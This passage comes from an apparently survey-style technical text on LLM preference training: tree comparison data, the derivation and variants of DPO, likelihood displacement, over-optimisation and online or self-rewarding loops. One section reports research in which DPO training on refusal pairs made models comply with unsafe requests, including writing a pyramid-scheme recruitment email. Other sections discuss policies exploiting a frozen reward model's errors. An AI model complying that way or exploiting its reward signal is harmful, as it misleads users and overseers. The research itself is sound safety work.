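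The comparison between PPO with tree data and DPO also contains an error. Its dialogue entry lists 73% wins and 37% losses, which add up to 110%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Both models are small and date from 2023, and a method that helps a model solve half of a set of school mathematics problems may do less for one that already solves nearly all of them.

### Why close comparisons might help or hurt

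Other work on choosing comparisons gives reasons to doubt that shared openings help in general. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied which pairs a developer should pay to have labelled. Under their assumptions, the gap between a DPO-trained policy and the best possible one is proportional to

trace(I(θ) · Σ⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labels. Here, the matrix I(θ) weights each parameter by its effect on the policy (it has nothing to do with the spread I above), and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each parameter. They proved that this quantity limits any other method of learning from the same pairs as well, up to a constant factor. Two near-identical replies add almost nothing to Σ, so comparing them is close to a waste of money.

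In a toy version of the smoothie example, suppose a reply's score depends only on its ingredients and its method, which matter equally, and that independent replies always differ by one unit in each, in random directions. Σ is then the identity matrix, and the trace is 1 + 1 = 2. If half of the pairs share their ingredients, as replies in a tree can, only the other half provide information about ingredients, and the trace becomes 2 + 1 = 3. The developer would need 50% more labels for the same result, so by this measure, holding part of a reply fixed only loses information.

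Han and colleagues recommend generating many replies and labelling only the most informative pairs. In one experiment, they used 175 comparisons to fine-tune GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Generating eight replies per prompt and choosing two by their criterion gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than comparing two arbitrary replies. Like tree data, this method changes which replies are compared without changing the number of labels, but it tends to favour pairs that differ in useful ways over similar pairs.

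Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two things that make a reward easier to learn. The margin is the difference in score between replies, and connectivity measures how well the comparisons determine the differences that matter at test time. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP had a smaller margin than the one trained on HH-RLHF (8.8 against 10.8) but over four times the connectivity, and it was more accurate (78% against 74%). The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs was the most accurate, at 82%.

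If each reply had a score independent of the others, trees would have no advantage in connectivity, because random pairs from eight leaves form the same graph of comparisons as random pairs from eight independent replies. Any benefit must therefore come from how a reward model generalises between similar texts, which the inductive-bias edges are meant to capture.

Comparing replies that branch from a shared opening may also reduce the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected replies. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) measured how good a reply was likely to be given only its first few words. The gap between preferred and rejected replies appeared very early and then grew more slowly. Replies with the same opening can't differ in the part where much of this gap arises.

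Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be misspecified when the preferred reply is an edited version of the rejected one. Replies that branch from a shared beginning overlap in a similar way, although the language model generates their endings separately. This overlap alone doesn't violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, because if people's choices follow the rule for every pair of replies, they follow it for these pairs too.

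The best argument for trees is probably that they reduce noise, which these theories treat simply. Two independent replies differ in dozens of ways, any of which can affect which reply is preferred, and a small reward model can't represent many of them. Replies with a shared opening differ in fewer ways, so the label gives more information about the differences that remain. An annotator may also judge two endings more reliably than two unrelated replies. The gain in mathematics fits this explanation, since a single wrong step can make a solution incorrect, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

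### Branching in later training methods

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication of the comparison between tree and chain reward models. Developers have adopted the underlying idea elsewhere, mostly for tasks where a program can check the result.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, a technique for finding single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct final answer. In one example, the report estimates the chance of success after each token of a GPT-4o solution to a mathematics problem, using 529 fresh completions. Microsoft used the technique to make preference pairs for Phi-4's first round of DPO. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of outputs, with GPT-4o as the judge for pairs that needed one, so branching supplemented ordinary comparisons.

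*What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly recommends, for agents that operate websites, finding two attempts that reached the same page and then acted differently, such as one that set a priority field to "High", as instructed, and one that set it to "Low". The pair isolates that decision, whereas comparing the two whole attempts would treat every step of the failed one as a mistake. Training directly on such data may need a different loss, however. *TPO* (2024) reports that DPO separates good and bad replies less clearly when they share long stretches of reasoning, and proposes a method that trains on whole preference trees.

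Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses trees inside reinforcement learning. Its usual baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the replies are independent, a low score gives little indication of where a reply went wrong. If several continuations start from the same point, their scores show whether the next step helped. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore compares each continuation with its siblings, and *BranPO* (2026) notes that a good and a bad ending to the same opening form an implicit preference pair.

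Branching also saves computation, because the model doesn't have to generate the opening again. According to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a continuation from a random point takes about half as much computation as a full attempt. Two full attempts with two extra branches each therefore give six results for about the computation of four full attempts.

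*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides the clearest test at equal compute. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts. With 16 independent attempts per question, the model averaged 33.9 across four benchmarks. With eight attempts and two extra branches from each, it averaged 36.1. A smaller test found a larger gain, from 31.8 to 36.8, but its tree version used about twice as much compute as its baseline, counting each branch as half an attempt. The rewards in these tests were for correct answers, so the results support branching as a way to find out which step mattered, but they are weaker evidence about human preferences.

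Developers are still working out where to branch. Qiu and colleagues split their trees at punctuation once a segment is long enough, whether or not anything important happens there. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) scores the possible branching points in each finished attempt and splits at the highest-scoring one. *LEAF* (2026) samples ordinary independent replies and builds the tree afterwards by grouping those that start with exactly the same tokens. This only works when independent replies share an opening, but when they do, chain data already provides part of the benefit of a tree.

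## Direct preference optimisation: training on the comparisons themselves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the standard pipeline's comparisons but replaces the two stages that follow them with a single classification loss. Tree data, by contrast, changes only which replies people compare. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss in a few lines from the formula for the optimal policy.

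### From the optimal policy to a loss

For a given reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In the standard pipeline, developers have r and want π. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for r. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The second isn't, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

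r(A) − r(B) = β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)).

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance of a human verdict in terms of the policy alone:

P(A beats B) = σ(β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

Nothing is lost with Z, because comparisons never fix the absolute level of a reward anyway.

The last step is to look for the policy that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. For each pair, the loss is

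loss = −log σ(β · log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β · log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))).

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, in place of the score.

The earlier example with three replies, where β was 1, shows the algebra at work.

| Reply | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0 |
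| B | 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 2 |

The log-ratios are calculated from the unrounded probabilities. Each is log Z, or 1.03, below the original reward, so the differences between replies are still exactly 1 and 1.

Rafailov and colleagues use this shift to prove that DPO doesn't restrict which preferences a model can learn. Subtracting β · log Z from any reward turns it into a log-ratio without changing any predicted verdict. The proof requires that the reference policy gives every reply some probability and that the policy can take any form, a condition that real networks meet only roughly.

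For each pair, a training step needs the log-probability of both replies under the policy and under the reference policy, which makes four numbers. The policy doesn't generate any text during the step. The same cancellation works for full rankings, so a developer with rankings like InstructGPT's doesn't have to break them into pairs.

The gradient shows what each step does. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

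−β · σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)) · [∇ log π(winner) − ∇ log π(loser)].

Descending it makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in the middle is a weight that depends on how badly the policy currently ranks the pair. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. If the rejected reply is two points ahead, the weight is 0.88, and if it is two points behind, 0.12. (The paper's appendix prints the weight with its sign reversed. The main text has it right.)

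The weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an unweighted objective, which raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. This probably happened because such an objective can always improve by making the rejected reply less probable, whereas DPO gives a pair little weight once the model has separated the two replies.

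### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the results are now mostly history.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large had to complete film reviews positively from their opening words. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method obtained. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to turn them into 150,000 preference pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had better information than DPO, so it must have lost because it optimised the objective less well. The experiment is therefore good evidence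 that DPO optimises efficiently, but it hardly helps to determine whether pairs or scores carry more information.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and an existing set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. At high temperatures PPO could do as badly as the original GPT-J, while DPO's performance dropped much less. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked to consider concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it produced verdicts closer to the human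 ones. That is reasonable, but it is uncomfortable that changing the prompt's wording changed which method won.

The third task was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from Anthropic and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred replies in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers had no proper comparison with PPO. They tried a public PPO model trained on the same data but found no prompt or temperature that made it better than untuned Pythia, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

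The DPO and PPO models for summarising Reddit posts also summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have helped it handle new material.

DPO needed almost no tuning in these experiments, which probably contributed more to its popularity than a few points of win rate. But PPO is sensitive to its settings, and a weak PPO run makes any method compared with it look better. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite later findings that PPO does better than DPO when the preference data lacks diversity.

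### Four variants

Researchers have since proposed a great many changes to the loss. Four are common enough to need a description:

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, uses a squared loss that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, and it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single replies that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs.
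- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference policy and compares the two replies' average log-probability per token, with a minimum margin between them.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a term contrasting the odds of the two replies to the loss for supervised fine-tuning, so that one stage of training does both jobs.

*KTO* (2024) reports results that match or exceed those of methods that use pairs. It also concludes that no single loss is best in every setting, which is consistent with the large number of variants.

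One weakness of DPO is that it fits an unlimited gap when every label for a pair favours the same reply. IPO addresses this by setting a target of 1/(2β) for the gap. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so training can multiply the odds between the two replies by about 148, and going further would not reduce the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO didn't.

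But IPO doesn't fix another weakness of DPO. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both losses control only the ratio between the two replies' probabilities, not how far each probability moves from its starting point.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

Suppose that two replies each have a probability of 0.30 under the reference policy, and β is 1. DPO's loss on the pair starts at 0.69. After some training, the preferred reply's probability has fallen to 0.20 and the rejected reply's to 0.05. The preferred reply is now four times as likely as the other, and the loss has dropped to 0.22. But the pair has lost 0.35 of probability, more than half of what it had, to replies that nobody compared. If the two probabilities had moved to 0.48 and 0.12 instead, the loss would be the same 0.22, even though the pair would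 have kept its original total of 0.60.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Several teams had noticed that preferred replies often become less likely during DPO, and had attributed this to limited model capacity, long replies or large datasets. Razin and colleagues produced the effect without any of these by training models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and making both replies one token long.

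When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts. Most of the lost probability went harmlessly to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes". The results were worse when the two replies had similar meanings. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

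The cause is the geometry of the model's vocabulary. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores each token by taking the inner product of its vector with the model's current internal state. Training on a pair pushes the state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the vectors are similar, the difference omits most of what they have in common.

A toy model with one dimension illustrates this. Let a word's vector be a single number for how affirmative it is, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −2 − (−3) = 1, which points in the affirmative direction. A unit step in that direction changes each word's score by the word's own number, so "Yes" gains 2, "No" loses 2 and "Never" loses 3. "No" has risen by 1 relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has risen by 4 relative to "No". Real models have thousands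 of dimensions, and training also changes the tokens' vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same inner products drive the effect there.

For longer replies, they derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S(y) be the sum of the model's internal states as it reads reply y. Then

CHES = ⟨S(winner), S(loser)⟩ − ‖S(winner)‖².

A higher score means more similar replies and, in theory, more displacement. To test this, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on pairs with high scores made the preferred replies much less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict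 the effect.

That last result is relevant to tree data, where two replies can share an opening, because this kind of overlap in wording apparently predicts displacement poorly. The opening's log-probability appears in both halves of DPO's loss and cancels, so the loss directly trains only the endings.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Displacement becomes a safety problem when it shifts probability to harmful replies. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both of which already refused most dangerous requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, a model wrote two replies. A judge model marked whether each was a refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the winner. The researchers then ran DPO on the pairs.

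On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the models weren't trading safety for it.

This happened because over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, Llama declined twice, in almost identical words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the email. Much as with "No" and "Never", the loss made the rejected refusal less likely, which also made the preferred refusal less likely and compliance more likely.

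To remedy this, Razin and colleagues filtered the data. They ranked the pairs by a version of the CHES score that corrects for length and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them, and raised them more than the usual fix, which keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred reply. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rates dropped again.

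A major drawback of this filter is that it discards at least 85% of the labels. In this dataset, a developer could probably find most of the bad pairs without it, because the highest-scoring pairs were mainly two refusals or two harmful replies, which the judge had already labelled. The score would be more useful for data without such obvious categories.

The filter also didn't stop displacement. With the filter, the average log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 46 for Gemma and 28 for Llama, compared with 59 and 48 without it. With the supervised term, it rose by 20 and 29, but refusal rates improved less. The probability of the exact preferred text is therefore a poor measure of harm, which depends on whether the replies that gain probability are also refusals.

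Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, go further and argue that the preferred replies must become somewhat less likely. Developers usually train the reference policy on these replies first, so the replies look like samples from it. The average log-ratio of the replies is then roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference policy to the new one, so it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In their experiments, summaries first improved as the preferred replies became less likely, and only later got worse. Razin and colleagues similarly accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

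### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation against a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't have. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue training and asked whether it was another form of over-optimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with three direct methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss). They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. When β allowed a lot of movement, models usually peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline didn't come from repeated training on the same pairs.

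The curve even had a familiar shape. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates fitted

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

which Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Size helped: the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

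Length is an obvious possible cause of the over-optimisation, since preference data tends to favour longer replies and DPO exaggerates this tendency. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but it didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

After controlling for model size, the researchers found almost no relation between the quality of the summaries and either the training loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs. A developer therefore couldn't use either measure to decide when to stop training, and would have to judge fresh samples from the policy.

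Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues blame the gaps in the data. A dataset of pairs covers a tiny fraction of the possible replies, and the loss doesn't depend on the probabilities of the rest. Their smallest example has three replies, the first two equally likely under the reference policy. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has seen the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. It is therefore just as low for a policy that gives them a probability of 0.001 each and the unseen reply 0.998 as for one that gives them 0.5 each.

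A separate reward model would have no more data on the third reply, but if it scored all three replies the same, the KL penalty would make the reference policy the only optimum. In two-stage training, that penalty covers everything the policy might generate, whereas in DPO it enters only through the log-ratios of the recorded replies, so a gap in the data can cause a large shift in behaviour.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

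Some recent work drops the implicit reward and uses a new loss, with one term for fitting the preferences and another for keeping the model close to the reference policy.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theorem about any loss that, like DPO's or IPO's, depends only on a gap between functions of the two probability ratios. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, if minimising such a loss produces a policy that does better than the reference on the poor prompts, that policy must do worse than the reference on the ideal ones.

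Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. People prefer A 80% of the time, and the reference policy already gives A a probability of 0.8. If the goal is to match people's preferences, the policy should not change. But at the reference policy both log-ratios are zero, so DPO's predicted probability that people prefer A is only 0.5. With β at 1, fitting the 80% preference multiplies the policy's odds of A by four, from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, which raises A's probability to 0.94.

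The theorem is sound, but it isn't really an argument against removing the reward model, because a perfect reward model would also lead to 0.94 under Dumoulin and colleagues' formula for the KL-penalised optimum. Hu and colleagues' method, EXPO, avoids the problem by aiming at a different optimum. They report that it beat DPO-type methods on real preference data and in controlled tests.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, aim at displacement more directly. Their loss adds a penalty for each reply separately:

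penalty = log cosh(½ · log(π(y)/π₀(y))), summed over the two replies.

The penalty is zero when neither probability has changed, and grows as either one rises or falls from its starting value. DPO gives the same loss to both outcomes in the earlier example, but the penalty is 0.38 when the probabilities fall from 0.30 each to 0.20 and 0.05, and 0.13 when they move to 0.48 and 0.12.

The experiments compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that also uses safety labels. Untuned models from eight families were each fine-tuned on instructions, then trained on a public set of safety preferences. DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful requests best, but they also refused more harmless ones and gave poorer answers. IPO avoided these problems but gained little safety. Suan came close to DPO on safety without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. In a run with Gemma 2, the preferred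 replies became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan largely prevented this. Lowering β to 0.01 on Llama 3.1 degraded DPO's answers so badly that its safety score became meaningless, while Suan stayed usable at every value tested.

The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings by experiment but ran the other methods with the default settings from the papers that introduced them. DPO made these models refuse too much, whereas it made Razin and colleagues' models refuse too little. The direction of the error seems to depend on the pairs and the model, so a developer can't know in advance which way to correct for it.

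### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Developers need only the preference pairs and the reference policy, whose log-probabilities they can compute once and save.

DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the KL objective, along with any flaws in them. The college-admissions chatbot, for instance, would still neglect the Pell Grant under DPO, since DPO and standard RLHF fit the same preference judgements using the same rule. Variants of DPO show that these parts can be removed separately: KTO works without pairs, IPO without the Bradley-Terry model, and SimPO without the reference policy.

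The sampling stage was useful because it scored the policy's current replies, including any that had gained probability by accident. A reward model may score such replies wrongly, but offline DPO does not evaluate them at all, even though both displacement and over-optimisation shift probability towards replies outside the data. However, the same loss also works on new pairs. A developer can sample two replies from the current policy, have them compared and train on the result.

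## Online loops: labelling the model's own new replies

During training, a policy's replies can become very different from those in a fixed dataset. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an Anthropic experiment in which replies were on average more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as probable under the tuned policy as under the model it started from. Online training adjusts to this shift by collecting labels on the current policy's replies.

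### One round of online DPO

Dong and colleagues give a practical version of the procedure. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several replies to each prompt in a batch, half of them at a higher sampling temperature for variety.
2. A labeller ranks the replies.
3. The best and worst replies to each prompt become a preference pair. If the two are the same, the developer drops the pair.
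4. The policy trains on all the pairs collected so far with the ordinary DPO loss. The reference policy is still the model before preference training.

The updated policy then writes the replies for the next round. In practice, developers treat these replies and their labels as fixed data, so the gradient has the same formula as in offline DPO. An exact gradient would also have to account for the policy's effect on which replies enter the loss, not only on how probable they are.

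Pairing the best reply with the worst gives the policy a clear difference to learn from. A reward model can rank eight replies with only eight scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 28 judgements.

In the earlier example of three replies, offline DPO could let the uncompared third reply take almost all the probability. An online loop can catch this drift, but it has to do so early. Suppose the third reply rises to a probability of 0.5 during training and the other two have 0.25 each. Eight samples will then include the third reply and at least one of the others more than 99% of the time, so the labeller can compare them. But if the third reply has already reached 0.998, the chance that eight samples include anything else is only 1.6%, and most rounds would produce no usable pair.

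### Three kinds of labeller

Dong and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the labeller. They wanted a recipe that researchers outside the large companies could afford, and human labels cost too much, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on public preference datasets. Their policy was a Llama 3 model of the same size, which went through three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. (The paper gives the number of replies per prompt as eight in one place and 16 in another.)

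Dong and colleagues mainly tested their model on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's. With an adjustment for length, the model won 10.2% of comparisons before preference training, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after the online rounds. Its score on school mathematics also rose from 74% to 81%, though offline DPO alone achieved most of that gain. They could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8%, but they rejected that version because it did much worse on academic tests.

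Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a separate language model to label the policy's new replies at every training step. The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was the large version. The policy wrote two replies to each prompt, and the labeller compared them in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

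Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8%, with the rest ties. When they compared four methods at once, they chose online DPO 58% of the time and no other method more than 7%. The four included reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human labels and against one trained on AI labels. Offline DPO's win rate over the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

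However, this comparison changed two things at once, because offline DPO learned from old human labels and online DPO learned from a large language model's verdicts. The size of the labeller made a big difference. With Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large labeller, 47% with the small one and 36% with the extra-small one. Sampling fresh replies is therefore no guarantee of a better policy if the labels are poor. (Human raters were kinder to the extra-small labeller, and scored its policy about level with offline DPO.)

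Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a frozen reward model as the labeller. This version did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but won under 30% of comparisons against the version labelled by the large language model. Using a language model also lets developers change the labeller's instructions without collecting new data. When Guo and colleagues told the labeller to favour helpful and very short replies, the policy's average reply fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the starting model's 3.19.

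He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Direct Advantage Regression* by asking the labeller for scores instead of choices. They found that an AI model's scores agreed with people more often than its choices did. Their method, which uses the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning, beat both Guo and colleagues' method and online RLHF in tests judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

The policy can also label its own replies. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging replies. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair for DPO. The first round produced about 4,000 pairs and the second about 7,000.

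The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before the loop to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. More surprisingly, its judgements also improved. It ranked pairs of replies in the same order as people 78.7% of the time before the loop and 81.7% at the end. Most of its gain as a judge came before the loop, when training on examples of good judgements, selected using human rankings, raised this agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

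Yuan and colleagues did not adjust their win rates for length, and the average reply grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so longer replies might explain some of the gain. The method also did little to improve the model's mathematics. To address this, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

### Two meanings of "online"

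Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy writes the replies and a labeller is available to compare them. The labeller can be a person, a reward model or a language model. By this definition, the reinforcement learning in the standard pipeline is online, even though it uses no new human labels. Dong and colleagues describe online learning as asking people about the replies of intermediate models, but they use their reward model as an affordable substitute for human labellers.

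The difference matters because, as Panchenko noted of the standard pipeline, a frozen reward model adds no new data about people's preferences. If it scores long replies too highly in the first round, it will still do so in the tenth, after the policy has had nine more rounds to exploit the error. People, by contrast, can notice that the replies have become too long.

| Who labels the new replies | Where the labeller's knowledge of preferences comes from | New human judgements during training |
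|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward model | Old comparisons | None |
| A separate language model | Its earlier training and its instructions | None |
| The policy itself | Pretraining and a few thousand human examples | None |
| People | Their own judgement | Every round |

A separate language model can still add knowledge that the policy lacks, especially if it is larger. A fixed reward model can also help, perhaps because judging replies generalises better than writing them, as Dong and colleagues suggest. But neither can measure what people think of the new replies.

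Dong and colleagues cite a theorem for rewards that are a weighted sum of d features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d rounds with d/ε² comparisons each are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one. The theorem requires a second policy chosen to produce informative replies, and it assumes that the labels come from the true source of preferences. If they come from a reward model instead, the "best" policy is only the best according to that reward model, including its mistakes.

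It is hard to collect human labels fast enough for online training. Guo and colleagues saw a change in the policy after about 2,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or about 256,000 pairs. Developers who use human labellers therefore usually collect labels in a few large rounds. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and Llama as systems where repeated rounds have worked. It also notes that these rounds usually rely on the policy's randomness to produce informative replies, which wastes labels.

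### When the judge's mistakes feed back into its training

A policy that judges its own replies can get worse at judging as it learns to answer, because both jobs use the same parameters. If it labels some bad replies as good, training on those labels also changes how it judges, and it may make more mistakes in the next round. A frozen reward model can also give the policy bad training signals, but its own errors don't grow.

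Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this effect on prompts from a public safety dataset. They used GPT-5 to score each answer and to check the model's own judgement of it. Llama 3.2 3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% after three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. Its agreement with GPT-5 about its own answers fell from 72% to 44%. The study's three larger models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, were stable on the same prompts.

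To find out how accurate a judge has to be, Zhu and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B and deliberately reversed some of its verdicts.

| Judge's initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

For this model and task, the loop stopped helping when agreement fell to about 80%. The threshold was different for the 3-billion-parameter model, so developers can't use 80% as a general rule.

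A second experiment separated the direct harm of bad labels from the harm of feedback. Zhu and colleagues gave two copies of the model the same first update, then let one keep judging with its changing parameters and gave the other a frozen judge. When initial agreement was 72.1%, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. The first update had lowered quality by only about half a point, so nearly all the damage came from feedback. When initial agreement was 17.0%, quality fell by a further 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

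Freezing the judge as a remedy also prevents the kind of improvement in judging that Yuan and colleagues saw. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise. At the start of each round, they take 16 sample answers and calculate which directions of parameter change would most affect the model's judgments of them. During training, they halve the part of each update in those directions. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting point. The three larger models lost at most 0.3 points compared with ordinary self-rewarding training. In a stress test with Qwen 2.5 7B, the method finished at 81.7% and a frozen judge at 79.4%, both well below the initial 86.6%.

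Other remedies try to improve the labels. One, called CREAM, gives more weight to pairs that successive versions of the model rank in the same order, but it also collapsed in Zhu and colleagues' stress tests. Successive versions can agree on a wrong ranking. Another remedy has the model evaluate its own judgements as well as its replies, but it uses the same parameters for both, so some errors may survive both stages.

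A more basic problem is that small models often can't tell their own replies apart. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried Yuan and colleagues' method on Mistral-7B, and the model gave over 80% of its replies four out of five. So instead of asking the model to judge, they prompted it to write one reply worth ten out of ten and another worth a lower score, and labelled the first as better. They raised the lower score from three to five to nine over the rounds to make the pairs harder. The resulting model won 34.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length. This method avoids relying on a poor judge, but it includes no check that the reply meant to be worse really is worse.

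### Updating the reward model along with the policy

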